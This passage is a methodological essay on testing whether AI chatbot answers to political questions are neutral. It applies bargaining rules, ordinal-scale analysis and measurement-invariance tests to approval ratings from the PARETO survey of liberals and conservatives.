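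Some rules need more than comparable levels and units. In Roberts's example, the welfare of two people is either (10, 10) or (8, 14). A rule that treats these outcomes as equally good must also treat (9, 12) and (6, 18) as equally good as (10, 10), because they differ from (8, 14) only in the size of the unit. A rule therefore can't allow small inequalities and be stricter about large ones unless the unit has a fixed meaning. A pass mark also needs a unit with a fixed meaning. If a government agency accepted any chatbot whose approval gap was below 0.05, it would need some reason to think that 0.05 was a small amount of approval.

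Researchers who don't trust any comparison between the sides can use what Roberts calls the conservative approach, which ranks one answer above another only when both sides agree. This approach would eliminate Grok's default but leave P, Q and R unranked.

### Measuring each side against its own range

Bargaining theory offers a way to choose between such answers. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule under which each party's gain counts as a share of the most it could have gained. Applied to AI answers, let $w_i$ and $b_i$ be side $i$'s lowest and highest scores among the answers on the frontier. The share of its range that side $i$ gets from answer $y$ is

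$$r_i(y)=\frac{s_i(y)-w_i}{b_i-w_i}$$

The rule picks the frontier answer that gives both sides the same share. If no answer does so exactly, Binois and colleagues use a version that picks the answer whose smaller share is largest.

An offset adds the same constant to $s_i$, $w_i$ and $b_i$, so it cancels in both subtractions. A stretch multiplies all of a side's scores by the same number, so it cancels in the division. Each side can therefore have its own offset and stretch without affecting the choice. Binois and colleagues explain that, for two parties, this is the only rule with this property that also chooses from the frontier, treats the parties alike, and ensures that neither loses when new options leave each party's best possible outcome unchanged.

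With only P, Q and R, Q would win automatically, because P is the conservatives' worst answer and R is the liberals' worst. Adding GPT's liberal answer, which conservatives score at 0.47 and liberals at 0.75, makes the test more meaningful. Conservative scores now run from 0.47 to 0.74 and liberal scores from 0.48 to 0.75, a range of 0.27 for each side. Q scores 0.21 above each side's minimum, or 78% of the range. GPT's default reaches 48% for conservatives and 89% for liberals, and Claude's default reaches 63% and 81% (own calculations from the rounded averages). On this measure, the balanced answer wins whatever the offset.

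The result depends on the endpoints. Suppose the team had also tested a harsher conservative answer that scored 0.76 with conservatives and 0.20 with liberals. The balanced answer's shares would change to 72% for conservatives and 89% for liberals, even though nobody's opinion of it had changed. Binois and colleagues warn that the choice of the worst point has a strong effect. PARETO has natural endpoints because the team wrote an answer for each side of every question, but a developer who could choose which extreme answers to include could influence the verdict.

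The cancellation also fails if a group uses the scale unevenly, for example by squeezing the scores at the top closer together. Binois and colleagues propose using ranks instead, which stay the same under any change that keeps the scores in order. Among PARETO's eight kinds of answer, this would make Claude's default the winner (own calculation). It ranks third with conservatives and joint third with liberals, while the balanced answer ranks second with conservatives and joint fifth with liberals. But the balanced answer's liberal score is only 0.01 below that of Claude's default, and it ranks lower because several default answers have almost the same liberal score. The result therefore depends heavily on which answers the team happened to test.

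### What the rule leaves out

The main objection to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is that it discards real differences along with measurement errors. Suppose conservatives hardly mind which answer they get, with scores from 0.62 to 0.68, while liberals care a great deal, with scores from 0.30 to 0.80. An answer that scores 0.65 with conservatives and 0.55 with liberals is halfway up each group's range. The rule treats the two groups' losses as equal, even though, if the scores are accurate, conservatives have given up 0.03 of approval compared with their favourite answer and liberals have given up 0.25.

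The rule also ignores how satisfied each side is overall. People who have learned to expect little from AI might rate even their favourite answer at 0.40, yet they would still count as fully served. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar problem for theories that treat everyone's best outcome as the same level of welfare, because people may have expensive tastes or may have adapted their preferences to poor circumstances.

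One reply is that equal treatment shouldn't depend on how strongly each side feels. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) justifies the rule on the grounds that two parties who could each have gained everything deserve equal shares. It cites an experiment by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello in which people preferred an outcome closer to the rule's than to that of John Nash's older solution, which responds more strongly to one party's bargaining advantage. The participants were not judging political texts, so the experiment supports the general idea of fairness more than its use here. A practical argument is that if stronger feelings earned a side more influence, its members could gain by exaggerating their ratings, and a side that habitually chose extreme answers would gain even without meaning to exaggerate.

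How convincing this is depends on whether the ignored information is meaningless or merely unavailable, a distinction that Roberts draws. If it made no sense to say that one side cares more than the other, the rule would lose nothing by ignoring such comparisons. But people understand these statements, and better evidence might show whether they are true. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) argues that social choice is possible without comparing welfare in the narrow sense, but that it still needs comparisons of a broader kind. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule fits that description, because it treats the two sides' favourite answers as equally good for their respective sides, with no check on whether they are.

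The reply is more convincing about strength of feeling than about overall satisfaction. A neutral AI system can reasonably give equal weight to a side that cares less. But Stray and colleagues want neutrality to produce a source of information that both sides trust. An answer that one side disapproves of can't do that, even if that side was offered nothing better.

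## Can the answer categories be treated as numbers?

People in the PARETO survey ticked phrases such as "disagree" and "strongly agree", which Stray and colleagues later converted to numbers. An approval score is the average of those numbers. Even if liberals and conservatives used the five phrases in the same way, the choice of numbers could determine which group has the higher average.

### What equal steps assume

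Statisticians call these answers ordinal data. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021) defines ordinal data as data whose accompanying information specifies an order for the possible values and nothing more. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since second place may be a second or an hour ahead of third. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, because a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. Averages have a clear meaning on an interval scale, but on an ordinal scale they depend on how far apart the categories are.

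Coding the five answers as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 treats them as an interval scale, in which every step is worth the same amount of approval. This equal spacing affects which group has the higher average, though the choice of 0 and 1 for the ends doesn't. For example, one person who drops from "strongly agree" to "neither" cancels out two who move up from "neither" to "agree". Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial for psychologists, explain why treating the steps as equal may be wrong. A respondent may see little difference between "completely disagree" and "moderately disagree", but a large one between "moderately disagree" and "moderately agree".

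### Two groups with the same average

Suppose two groups rate an AI answer as follows.

| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Neither | Agree | Strongly agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 5% | 5% | 35% | 35% | 0.65 |
| Group B | 0% | 5% | 45% | 35% | 15% | 0.65 |

The scores are equal, but 70% of group A agree or strongly agree, compared with 50% of group B. Group A also contains all the people who strongly disagree. The comparison comes out differently under other codings that keep the categories in order (own calculation). The last two rows merge categories, which turns the score into a simple percentage.

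| Coding, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" | Group A | Group B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 (equal steps) | 0.65 | 0.65 | Neither |
| 0, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65, 1 (larger steps at both ends) | 0.62 | 0.62 | Neither |
| 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1 (larger steps at the top) | 0.58 | 0.50 | A |
| 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1 (larger steps at the bottom) | 0.72 | 0.80 | B |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 (share who agree) | 0.70 | 0.50 | A |
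| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 (share who don't disagree) | 0.75 | 0.95 | B |

In this example everything depends on the value of "neither". The groups have the same percentages in "disagree" and "agree", so those two values cancel. If $m$ is the value of "neither", group A's lead is

$$0.20-0.40\,m$$

Group A is ahead if $m$ is below 0.5, and group B if it is above. The percentages don't show which case is right. Some people may tick "neither" because they find a text mildly acceptable, others because they have no opinion or didn't read it closely.

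### When no recoding can change the order

Some comparisons come out the same under every coding. To see which, let $S_k$ be the share of a group that answers above the boundary between category $k$ and the next one, and let $g_k$ be the size of that step. With "strongly disagree" at 0, the group's score is

$$g_1S_1+g_2S_2+g_3S_3+g_4S_4$$

If one group's share of answers above each of the four boundaries is at least as high as the other's, and higher at one or more, its average score is higher under any coding that gives each category a larger number than the one below it. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. If each group has the higher share at some boundary, neither dominates, and either can score higher depending on which step between categories the coding makes largest and by how much.

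Group A's shares are 80%, 75%, 70% and 35%, and group B's are 100%, 95%, 50% and 15%. Group B has the larger share at the lower two boundaries and group A at the upper two, so neither dominates. If 5% of group B's members moved from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", all four of group B's shares would fall by five points, and its score would fall by 0.05 under every coding that runs from 0 to 1.

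Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) argue in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* that researchers should check for dominance before comparing averages. One of their examples is a Pew Research Center survey from March 2020, in which more than 11,000 Americans rated how Donald Trump and their state officials were responding to Covid-19. Trump received slightly more "excellent" ratings than state officials (24% against 21%) but four times as many "poor" ones (32% against 8%). Schnuerch and colleagues concluded that it made little sense to discuss who did better overall. Splitting the sample by party solved the problem, because state officials dominated among Democrats and Trump dominated among Republicans.

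PARETO's scores are already split by side, which should remove some such crossings. But a side can still contain factions, such as people who want an AI to argue for their position and people who want it to stay out of the argument. Detecting a crossing also takes a lot of data. When Schnuerch and colleagues cut the pandemic counts to a tenth, leaving about 1,150 ratings each for Trump and the state officials, the evidence for a crossing fell from overwhelming to about 8 to 1. On a single issue, PARETO has only about 93 readers per side for each kind of answer.

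The same condition applies within a side. If two answers get similar average ratings from one side and neither dominates the other, a different coding could reverse their ranking and move one of them on or off the Pareto frontier.

### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists have argued about this problem mostly in research on happiness, where survey respondents typically choose between "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) worked out the conditions under which researchers can tell from such answers which of two groups is happier on average. They concluded that real data are unlikely ever to meet these conditions unless researchers add assumptions about how happiness is distributed. One reason is that people who choose the same category may differ in how happy they are.

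The usual added assumption is that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang showed that this settles which group is happier only if the two curves have exactly the same spread. Suppose one group has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The first looks happier. But survey answers don't reveal the units of happiness, so a critic can replace each person's value $h$ with $e^h$ and change the thresholds to match. Everyone stays in the same order and gives the same answers. The average of $e^h$ for a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is

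$$e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$$

This gives 2.72 for the first group and 3.06 for the second, which now looks happier because the new units give more weight to its happiest members.

In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research using transformations they considered plausible. The results cover the effects of marriage, children and disability, differences between countries, and the claim that happiness is U-shaped over a lifetime. Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups turn happiness into answers in the same way, and consistently found that they did not.

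Their critics have mostly accepted the mathematics and asked how extreme a transformation must be to reverse a result. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) measured how extreme a transformation is by dividing the standard deviation of the step sizes between categories by the largest standard deviation possible. The result is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. Using the share who agree as the measure gives a value of 1, because it places the entire distance between "neither" and "agree".

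Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 adults in the United States and Britain for a 2026 revision of the paper, to find out how unequal the steps are in people's minds. Participants moved sliders to show the distances between the eleven points of a life satisfaction scale. The researchers' preferred estimate of how unequal the steps were, on average, was 0.17, while random slider positions would give about 0.3. About 36% of participants wanted exactly equal steps, and very few had values above 0.5. Another method compared people's ratings of their own height and weight with the actual figures, and gave values between 0.14 and 0.24.

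Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers that used wellbeing scales. Some recoding could reverse the sign of about 60% of them, but mild recodings, with values below 0.20, could reverse only 25%. Mild recodings almost never reversed the statistically significant findings that the papers' conclusions relied on. Political scales were about as vulnerable as wellbeing scales. In top economics journals, some recoding could reverse 44% of estimates about political preferences and 41% of those about wellbeing.

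Effect sizes were much less reliable. Averaged across papers, the ratio between the effects of unemployment and income on wellbeing ranged from about 2 to 5 under plausible recodings. This matters for AI neutrality because maximum equal approval compares the sizes of gaps, not just their direction.

For two groups and five categories, Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula for the mildest recoding that erases a gap simplifies to

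$$C^*=\frac{|\bar d|}{\sqrt{3}\,\sigma_d}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the gap in scores on the equal-step coding, and $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the four differences between the groups' shares at the boundaries. The formula holds as long as every step stays positive. For groups A and B the four differences are −0.20, −0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, so $\sigma_d$ is 0.20.

Suppose the distributions of the two sides' answers to GPT's default differed in shape as much as those of groups A and B, and their scores differed by 0.12. Erasing that gap would require a value of 0.35, which is twice the average from the slider survey and would mean coding "neither" as 0.80. Erasing a gap of 0.01, like the balanced answer's, would require only 0.03 (own calculations). Unequal steps between the answer categories are therefore unlikely to explain GPT's gap, but they could easily change which side appears to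 approve slightly more of a balanced answer.

The slider result may not carry over exactly to PARETO, because people are probably more likely to imagine equal steps between eleven numbered points than between five phrases. The calculation also assumes that liberals and conservatives have the same steps. Kaiser and Lepinteur treated comparability between people as a separate problem, so their results don't rule out an offset between the two groups.

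### Errors from averaging ordered answers

Psychologists routinely average ordered answers. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) searched three leading journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, which include ratings from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data used methods designed for interval scales. *Ordinal Models* puts the number of articles at 68.

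Liddell and Kruschke showed that treating answer categories as numbers can produce false alarms (scores differ although latent means are equal), misses (scores are equal although latent means differ) and inversions (the group with the lower latent mean scores higher). All three can occur in the threshold model even when everyone has the same equally spaced thresholds. The table uses thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 (own calculation).

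| Group | Latent mean | Latent standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| X | 1.5 | 2 | 0.74 |
| Y | 1.8 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Z | 2.2 | 2 | 0.83 |

Comparing W with X gives a false alarm, comparing W with Z gives a miss, and comparing W with Y gives an inversion. These errors occur because the scale stops at "strongly agree". In the more varied groups, people who love the text have to tick the same box as people who only like it a lot, so their extra approval doesn't raise the average, while people who dislike the text still lower it.

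Errors are smaller nearer the middle of the scale, where PARETO's averages lie. If the opinions of a side scoring 0.71 were twice as spread out around the same mean, its score would be 0.65. If they were 20% more spread out, it would be 0.70 (own calculation). The second change is small, but as large as the balanced answer's gap. Averaging PARETO's seven statements would not remove such errors, since Liddell and Kruschke found that combining several ordinal questions does not reduce the problem.

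These demonstrations show that errors are possible, but not that they are common. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that about 5% of the regressions in their collection used an ordered probit model or a related adjustment. When they re-estimated these with ordinary linear regression, every result kept its sign and statistical significance.

### What ordered models fix

Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered probit models, which estimate the thresholds from the data instead of assuming equal steps. Bürkner and Vuorre give the probability that a person chooses category $k$ as

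$$\Pr(Y=k)=F(\tau_k-\eta)-F(\tau_{k-1}-\eta)$$

where $\eta$ is the latent opinion that the model predicts from the person's characteristics, and $F$ describes how people vary around that prediction. In an ordered probit model, $F$ is the normal distribution. An ordered logit model uses the logistic distribution, a similar curve with slightly more people at the extremes, and the two models usually lead to similar conclusions.

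Bürkner and Vuorre applied the probit model to the answers 829 Americans gave in 2006 when asked whether the government should fund stem-cell research. The estimated thresholds were −1.25, −0.64 and 0.57, so "probably fund" covered twice as much of the latent scale as "probably not fund". Compared with religious moderates, religious liberals were 0.31 standard deviations more favourable to funding and fundamentalists were 0.24 less favourable.

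In the original counts (own calculations here and below), a larger share of liberals than moderates, and of moderates than fundamentalists, gave the more favorable answers wherever the categories were split, so no coding would change the groups' order. But the coding determines which group the moderates were closer to. When people who would probably or definitely fund the research are counted together, moderates (76%) were closer to liberals (81%) than to fundamentalists (65%). When only those who would definitely fund it are counted, moderates (26%) were closer to fundamentalists (21%) than to liberals (42%). The coding could likewise change which AI answer has the smallest approval gap.

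Ordered models account for unequal spacing between answer categories, but only by assuming a distribution of opinion. Bond and Lang objected that the estimated distances between thresholds depend on which distribution is chosen. The standard model also assumes the same spread of opinion in every group. Bürkner and Vuorre show how to relax this by letting spread vary relative to a baseline group, but the groups must still share the same thresholds.

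A standard ordered probit model assumes that all groups share the same thresholds between answer categories, which is its most important limitation for AI neutrality. If conservatives needed to approve more strongly before ticking "agree", the model would estimate lower approval for them even if their actual approval were the same. The Berkeley team used a linear regression on the 0-to-1 scores alongside its averages. Replacing the regression with an ordered model would test whether unequal spacing between the categories matters, but it would not remove any offset caused by groups having different thresholds.

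### Which figures to report

The average is a reasonable summary if the steps between categories are roughly equal. It uses every answer, and it changes only a little when people move to a neighbouring category. But very different sets of answers can have the same average, as they do in groups A and B.

The percentage who agree is easier to explain than an average and requires no assumption about the spacing between answer categories. But it doesn't distinguish "agree" from "strongly agree", or indifference from strong disapproval. A group's tendency to give higher or lower ratings for the same opinion also distorts the percentage, so switching from averages would not protect a neutrality test from this problem.

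Another option is to compare medians. Kaiser and Lepinteur point out that recoding can't change which group has the higher median. With only five categories, however, many AI answers would share a median of "agree". They also mention a proposal by Liu and Netzer to record how quickly people respond. People tend to decide faster when their feeling is further from a threshold between categories, so response times can help to distinguish people who ticked the same one.

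The full distribution is the most informative choice. For each answer, researchers could publish the percentage of each side that rated it above each of the four category boundaries, which would let readers check for dominance and try other codings. But with 93 readers on each side, a difference between two percentages near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points (own calculation), so small crossings on a single issue could easily be due to chance.

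Stray and colleagues published a few figures of this kind, which combine both sides and use each participant's average over the seven statements. For balanced answers, 42% of these averages were 0.75 or more and 4% were 0.25 or less. The corresponding figures were 37% and 7% for default answers, and 34% and 14% for single-side answers. Balanced answers thus had the largest share of enthusiastic readers and the smallest share of hostile ones, so their overall popularity probably doesn't depend on the coding. Checking whether the approval gaps are equally secure requires the distributions for each side, which researchers can calculate from the public dataset.

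## How is it tested whether questions work alike in both groups?

One rating can't show whether two groups differ in approval or in how they use the scale, but ratings of several related statements can help. If conservatives approve of an AI answer less than liberals do, they should rate it lower on every statement that reflects approval. If they rate it lower on only one statement, that statement probably works differently for them. Statistical tests based on this idea check for measurement invariance, which means that the questions relate to the thing being measured in the same way in every group.

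### The factor model

The tests start from a model of how one feeling produces several ratings. Write $y_{ij}$ for person $i$'s rating on statement $j$, and $\eta_i$ for that person's latent approval. For people in group $g$,

$$y_{ij}=\nu_{jg}+\lambda_{jg}\,\eta_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

The intercept $\nu_{jg}$ is the expected rating for someone whose latent approval is zero. The loading $\lambda_{jg}$ is how much the rating rises when latent approval rises by one unit. The error $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else that affects the rating. Both the intercept and the loading can differ between groups.

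If the loadings are the same on both sides and $\alpha_C$ and $\alpha_L$ are the average latent approval of conservatives and liberals, the gap between their average ratings on statement $j$ is

$$(\nu_{jC}-\nu_{jL})+\lambda_j(\alpha_C-\alpha_L)$$

The first term comes from how the statement works, and the second from a real difference in approval. Any split between the two terms fits the data when there is only one statement, but when there are several, the same real difference has to account for the gaps on all of them, in proportion to their loadings.

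Suppose three statements have loadings of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and conservatives' latent approval is lower by 0.10. The model predicts rating gaps of −0.10, −0.09 and −0.08. If the third gap is instead −0.18, conservatives rate that statement 0.10 lower than the model predicts from their latent approval.

### Four levels of invariance

Researchers usually test invariance in steps (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022, *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*). They first fit the model to both groups with few restrictions. At each later step, they require more of the model to be equal across the groups and check whether the fit gets much worse.

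| Level | What must be equal in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements measure which trait | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the trait is related to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | Also the variance of the errors | Nothing further |

Metric invariance makes the two groups' units comparable, and scalar invariance makes their levels comparable. Concluding that both sides approve of an answer equally therefore requires scalar invariance. Most applied researchers don't test for strict invariance, because comparing latent averages doesn't require it.

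Latent approval has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to set them. At the configural level they set each group's average to 0, which rules out any comparison of averages. At the scalar level they set only one group's average to 0, and they can estimate the other group's average because the intercepts are shared.

Researchers once relied on a chi-square test to check whether the fit had worsened by more than chance would explain. In large samples, this test rejects invariance over differences too small to matter. Many now use the comparative fit index (CFI), which is close to 1 when a model fits well. By convention, the configural model needs a CFI of at least 0.95, and each later step passes if the CFI falls by no more than about 0.01.

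These cut-offs are based on how well the model fits, so a fall of 0.01 in the CFI doesn't show how wrong the estimated approval gap might be. For a neutrality test, it would be more useful to report how much that gap changes when the model allows for the differences found in how the questions work.

### The version for ordered categories

The basic model treats ratings as numbers. For ratings in five categories, researchers can combine it with the threshold model. Latent approval and error then produce an unobserved response to each statement, and four thresholds determine which category that response falls into. *Does Acquiescence Disagree with Measurement Invariance Testing?* (2023) gives the recommended order of testing: configural invariance, then equal thresholds, then equal loadings, then equal intercepts.

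Two groups can pass the test for equal thresholds even when their thresholds differ, because researchers leave the second group's intercepts and the spread of its responses free during this step. If the second group's four thresholds are all higher by the same amount, it still passes, because a lower intercept has the same effect. It also passes if its thresholds are evenly closer together, because a wider spread of responses can account for the difference.

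The threshold step can detect uneven changes in the thresholds. For example, a habit of choosing the ends of the scale might move only the lowest and highest thresholds towards the middle, leaving the middle category the same width. Shifting or uniformly stretching the whole set of thresholds could not produce this pattern. The intercept step can detect a shift that moves all of a statement's thresholds equally, if the shift is larger for some statements than for others.

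### Finding the statements that differ

Differential item functioning (DIF) means that people from two groups answer a question differently even though they are equal on what it measures. Uniform DIF is a difference in intercepts. For example, at every level of approval, conservatives might rate "This AI response includes my view" 0.10 lower than liberals who approve of the text just as much.

Nonuniform DIF is a difference in loadings. Suppose the loading of "This AI response is fair" is 0.9 for liberals and 0.5 for conservatives, and that liberals and conservatives with average latent approval give the same rating. Conservatives will then rate the response 0.08 lower than liberals when both have latent approval 0.2 above average, and 0.08 higher when both are 0.2 below average. These differences can cancel out in group averages, so averages alone might not reveal them.

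One common test adds a direct effect of group membership to the model. With $x_i$ as 1 for conservatives and 0 for liberals,

$$y_{ij}=\nu_j+\lambda_j\eta_i+\beta_jx_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

The model also lets average latent approval differ between the groups. If $\beta_j$ is not zero, people with the same latent approval answer statement $j$ differently, on average, depending on their group. Leitgöb and colleagues note that this approach needs smaller samples than fitting a separate model to each group. Its standard form assumes equal loadings, so it detects only uniform DIF. Researchers can add an interaction between group and latent approval to test for nonuniform DIF.

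In all these tests, researchers have to assume that some statements, the anchors, work alike in both groups before they can say that another works differently. Suppose four statements have equal loadings and the gaps between the groups are −0.12, −0.12, −0.02 and −0.02. The ratings fit two accounts equally well. If the first two statements are the anchors, the real gap is −0.12 and conservatives are unusually generous on the last two. If the last two are the anchors, the real gap is −0.02 and conservatives are unusually harsh on the first two.

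### When some statements fail

Full scalar invariance is rare in survey research. Meitinger, Davidov and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement Invariance*, find this unsurprising because the standard test requires exact equality, even when differences are too small to matter. Invariance can fail because the trait means different things to the groups, or because the way the survey was run or a particular question was worded affected them differently.

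Partial invariance is a compromise that requires only some questions to work alike. Some methodologists consider two questions with equal loadings and intercepts enough to compare group averages. Leitgöb and colleagues report that earlier studies disagreed about this, but a detailed 2019 simulation found partial invariance sufficient under a range of conditions. Researchers still have to choose the right two questions, and their choice can determine the result, as in the example above.

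Approximate methods do not require every question to work exactly alike in both groups. A Bayesian version assumes that the differences in how each question works are probably close to zero, for instance with a variance of 0.01, but allows larger estimates if the data support them. This works well when there are many small differences that cancel out, but it can distort the results if a few differences are large.

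Alignment assumes instead that most intercepts and loadings are equal and a few are not. It starts from the configural model and chooses the group averages and variances that minimize non-invariance, without worsening the fit. It was designed for comparing many groups, such as dozens of countries. Two political sides and seven statements provide much less information for identifying which statements are the exceptions.

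### Treating ideology as continuous

Dividing people into liberals and conservatives hides differences within each group. Brandt, He and Bender (2021), in *Registered Report*, used moderated nonlinear factor analysis, in which intercepts and loadings can change gradually with ideology. They coded ideology $x$ from 0 (strongly liberal) to 1 (strongly conservative) and added a measure of extremity, $z=(2x-1)^2$, which is 0 in the centre and 1 at both ends. The intercept of question $j$ is then

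$$\nu_j(x)=a_j+b_jx+c_jz$$

Loadings have the same form. If $b_j$ is not zero, the question works differently for liberals and conservatives. If $c_j$ is not zero, it works differently for people with strong ideological identities on either side. Without the extremity term, if a sample had more extreme liberals than extreme conservatives, a response pattern shared by people with strong identities on both sides could look specific to liberals.

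Brandt and colleagues first fitted a model in which ideology affected only the average and variance of the trait. Then they let ideology affect one question at a time, using all the others as anchors. Next, they put all the suspect questions into one model, correcting for multiple tests. Finally, they re-estimated the ideological difference in the trait and compared it with the original estimate. This comparison shows whether differential item functioning (DIF) affects the conclusion, which a pass-or-fail test for DIF does not show.

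### The blind spot

Ratings can pass an invariance test even though the groups use the scale differently, if one group is more generous on every question. Suppose both sides approve of an answer equally, but conservatives rate it 0.08 lower on every statement. If the loadings are equal, a latent approval gap of 0.08 fits these ratings perfectly. The model then estimates lower approval among conservatives, and the test detects no problem with the statements.

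Unequal loadings help only a little. With loadings of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, a latent gap of −0.088 would produce rating gaps of −0.088, −0.079 and −0.070 (own calculation). All three are within 0.01 of the real figure of −0.08. More participants would make these small mismatches easier to detect, but researchers could equally interpret them as slight DIF in particular statements. Alignment has the same weakness, because it attributes differences in ratings mainly to differences in the trait.

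*Does Acquiescence Disagree with Measurement Invariance Testing?* used simulated surveys in which one of two groups tended to agree with statements regardless of content. The simulations varied the number of statements (12 or 24) and the size of each group (250 or 1,000). When all the statements pointed in the same direction, this tendency did not affect the invariance tests. According to the study, it can also bias the comparison of latent averages even when invariance appears to hold.

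When half the statements were reverse-worded, a strong habit of agreeing made the model fail at the configural level, because a single trait could no longer explain the ratings. Adding this habit to the model as a second trait that affects every statement equally solved the problem.

### What a reverse-worded statement can reveal

PARETO includes one reverse-worded statement, "This AI response is biased against my view". Someone who approves of the text will disagree with it and agree with the six favourable statements, while someone who agrees readily with any statement will tend to agree with all seven.

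In a simple case, the two effects can be separated with a little algebra. Let $\alpha$ be the real approval gap between conservatives and liberals, and $a$ the difference in how readily they agree. Assume that all seven statements are equally sensitive to both. If $G$ is the gap on the favourable statements and $R$ is the gap on the reverse-worded one before its scores are reversed, then $G=\alpha+a$ and $R=-\alpha+a$, so

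$$\alpha=\frac{G-R}{2},\qquad a=\frac{G+R}{2}$$

Suppose $G$ is −0.12. If $R$ is 0.12, the whole gap is real. If $R$ is only 0.04, the real gap is −0.08, and the other −0.04 comes from conservatives being less ready to agree with anything.

General leniency towards AI is harder to detect. A lenient rater marks an AI answer better than they feel it deserves, for instance because they don't expect much from a machine. This makes them more likely to agree that the answer is fair and to disagree that it is biased. If leniency adds $g$ to the ratings of fairness and subtracts $g$ from the ratings of bias, then $G=\alpha+g$ and $R=-\alpha-g$. The formula then gives a real gap of $\alpha+g$ and no difference in agreement, so it counts all the leniency as approval.

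A single reverse-worded statement is also weak evidence about a general readiness to agree. Conservatives might agree that an answer is biased against them because they expect AI companies to be hostile, even if they like the text about as much as liberals do. That would be DIF in that statement, but the formula would count half of it as general readiness to agree. Several reverse-worded statements about different faults, such as leaving out important facts or being hard to follow, would help separate the two explanations.

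### What the correlations in PARETO show

Stray and colleagues pooled all participants to calculate the correlations that they took as evidence of a single form of approval. They had expected these correlations based on research on the credibility of news. The two statements about the AI system, on trust and future use, correlated slightly less strongly with the rest. The reverse-worded statement had the weakest correlations, which the researchers attributed to the extra mental effort that reversed wording requires.

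Ready agreement would produce the same pattern. If approval accounts for 50% of the variance in each statement, ready agreement for 10%, and error for the rest, two favourable statements would have a correlation of 0.6. A favourable statement and the reverse-worded one would have a correlation of 0.4 after the latter's scores are reversed, because ready agreement then lowers the correlation (own calculation). Effort and ready agreement could both contribute, and the pooled figures can't separate them.

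These correlations do not test invariance, because they hardly change when intercepts differ between groups. Suppose the ratings of two statements each have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.70 within each side, and the two sides have the same size and the same averages. If every conservative rating on one statement is 0.10 lower, the correlation within each side stays the same, and the pooled correlation falls only from 0.70 to 0.69. If conservative ratings are 0.10 lower on both statements, the pooled correlation rises to 0.71, so a shared offset makes the statements look slightly more consistent (own calculations).

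Pooling can also hide differences in loadings, because a correlation of 0.8 on one side and 0.6 on the other would look like about 0.7 overall. It also mixes differences between people with differences between texts. Participants read anything from a balanced answer to one that argued only against them, and differences this large will push most ratings up or down together.

The regression by Stray and colleagues didn't test whether the statements work alike on both sides. It included an average effect for each statement but no interaction between statement and side, so it assumed that the gap between the sides was the same on all seven. The similar general pattern across the statements makes large differences in how they work unlikely, but it doesn't rule out differences of a few hundredths, which is the size of many of the gaps.

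The statements don't all seem to work alike for different kinds of answer. Including the opposing view lowered approval more than it lowered agreement that the answer was fair. If a single trait determined both ratings in the same way for every text, two strongly correlated statements should have fallen by more similar amounts. People may call a balanced answer fair but still wish it had taken their side. A study that compares two sides' approval across eight kinds of answer therefore needs questions that work alike for each kind of answer as well as for each side.

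### A test the public data would allow

The PARETO dataset contains 29,736 sets of seven ratings, each with the participant's position on the issue. That is enough for a proper test if researchers pool the data across issues or across kinds of answer. If the two sides are equal in size, each kind of answer has about 1,860 sets of ratings per side, and each issue has about 740 per side (own calculations). Both figures are well above the simulation study's minimum of 250 people per group. Testing each kind of answer separately on each issue would leave too few sets.

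The test could start with the five statements about the answer, since the two about the AI system came in a separate block and may reflect a second trait. The researchers would keep the original five rating categories instead of converting them to numbers. Because each person rated four answers, they would also have to account for repeated ratings, for example by repeating the analysis with one randomly chosen answer per person.

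The researchers would first fit the configural model in both groups, with and without a second trait for the tendency to agree with statements. With only one reverse-worded statement, the estimate of that trait would depend heavily on that statement and might not be stable. In the simulations, models with an agreement trait often failed to produce a stable estimate when no statement was reversed. The researchers would then test thresholds, loadings and intercepts in turn, and repeat the steps across the eight kinds of answer.

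The most useful result would be the approval gap for each kind of answer before and after allowing for DIF, with several choices of anchor statements. If GPT's gap stayed near −0.12 whichever anchors the researchers chose, the wording of the approval statement would be an unlikely explanation, although a general offset would still be possible. If the gap varied between −0.12 and −0.04, the conclusion would depend on which anchor statements one trusts. Adding participants' self-described ideology to the model would also show whether DIF varies with a person's position on the issue or their wider politics.

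### Is invariance necessary?

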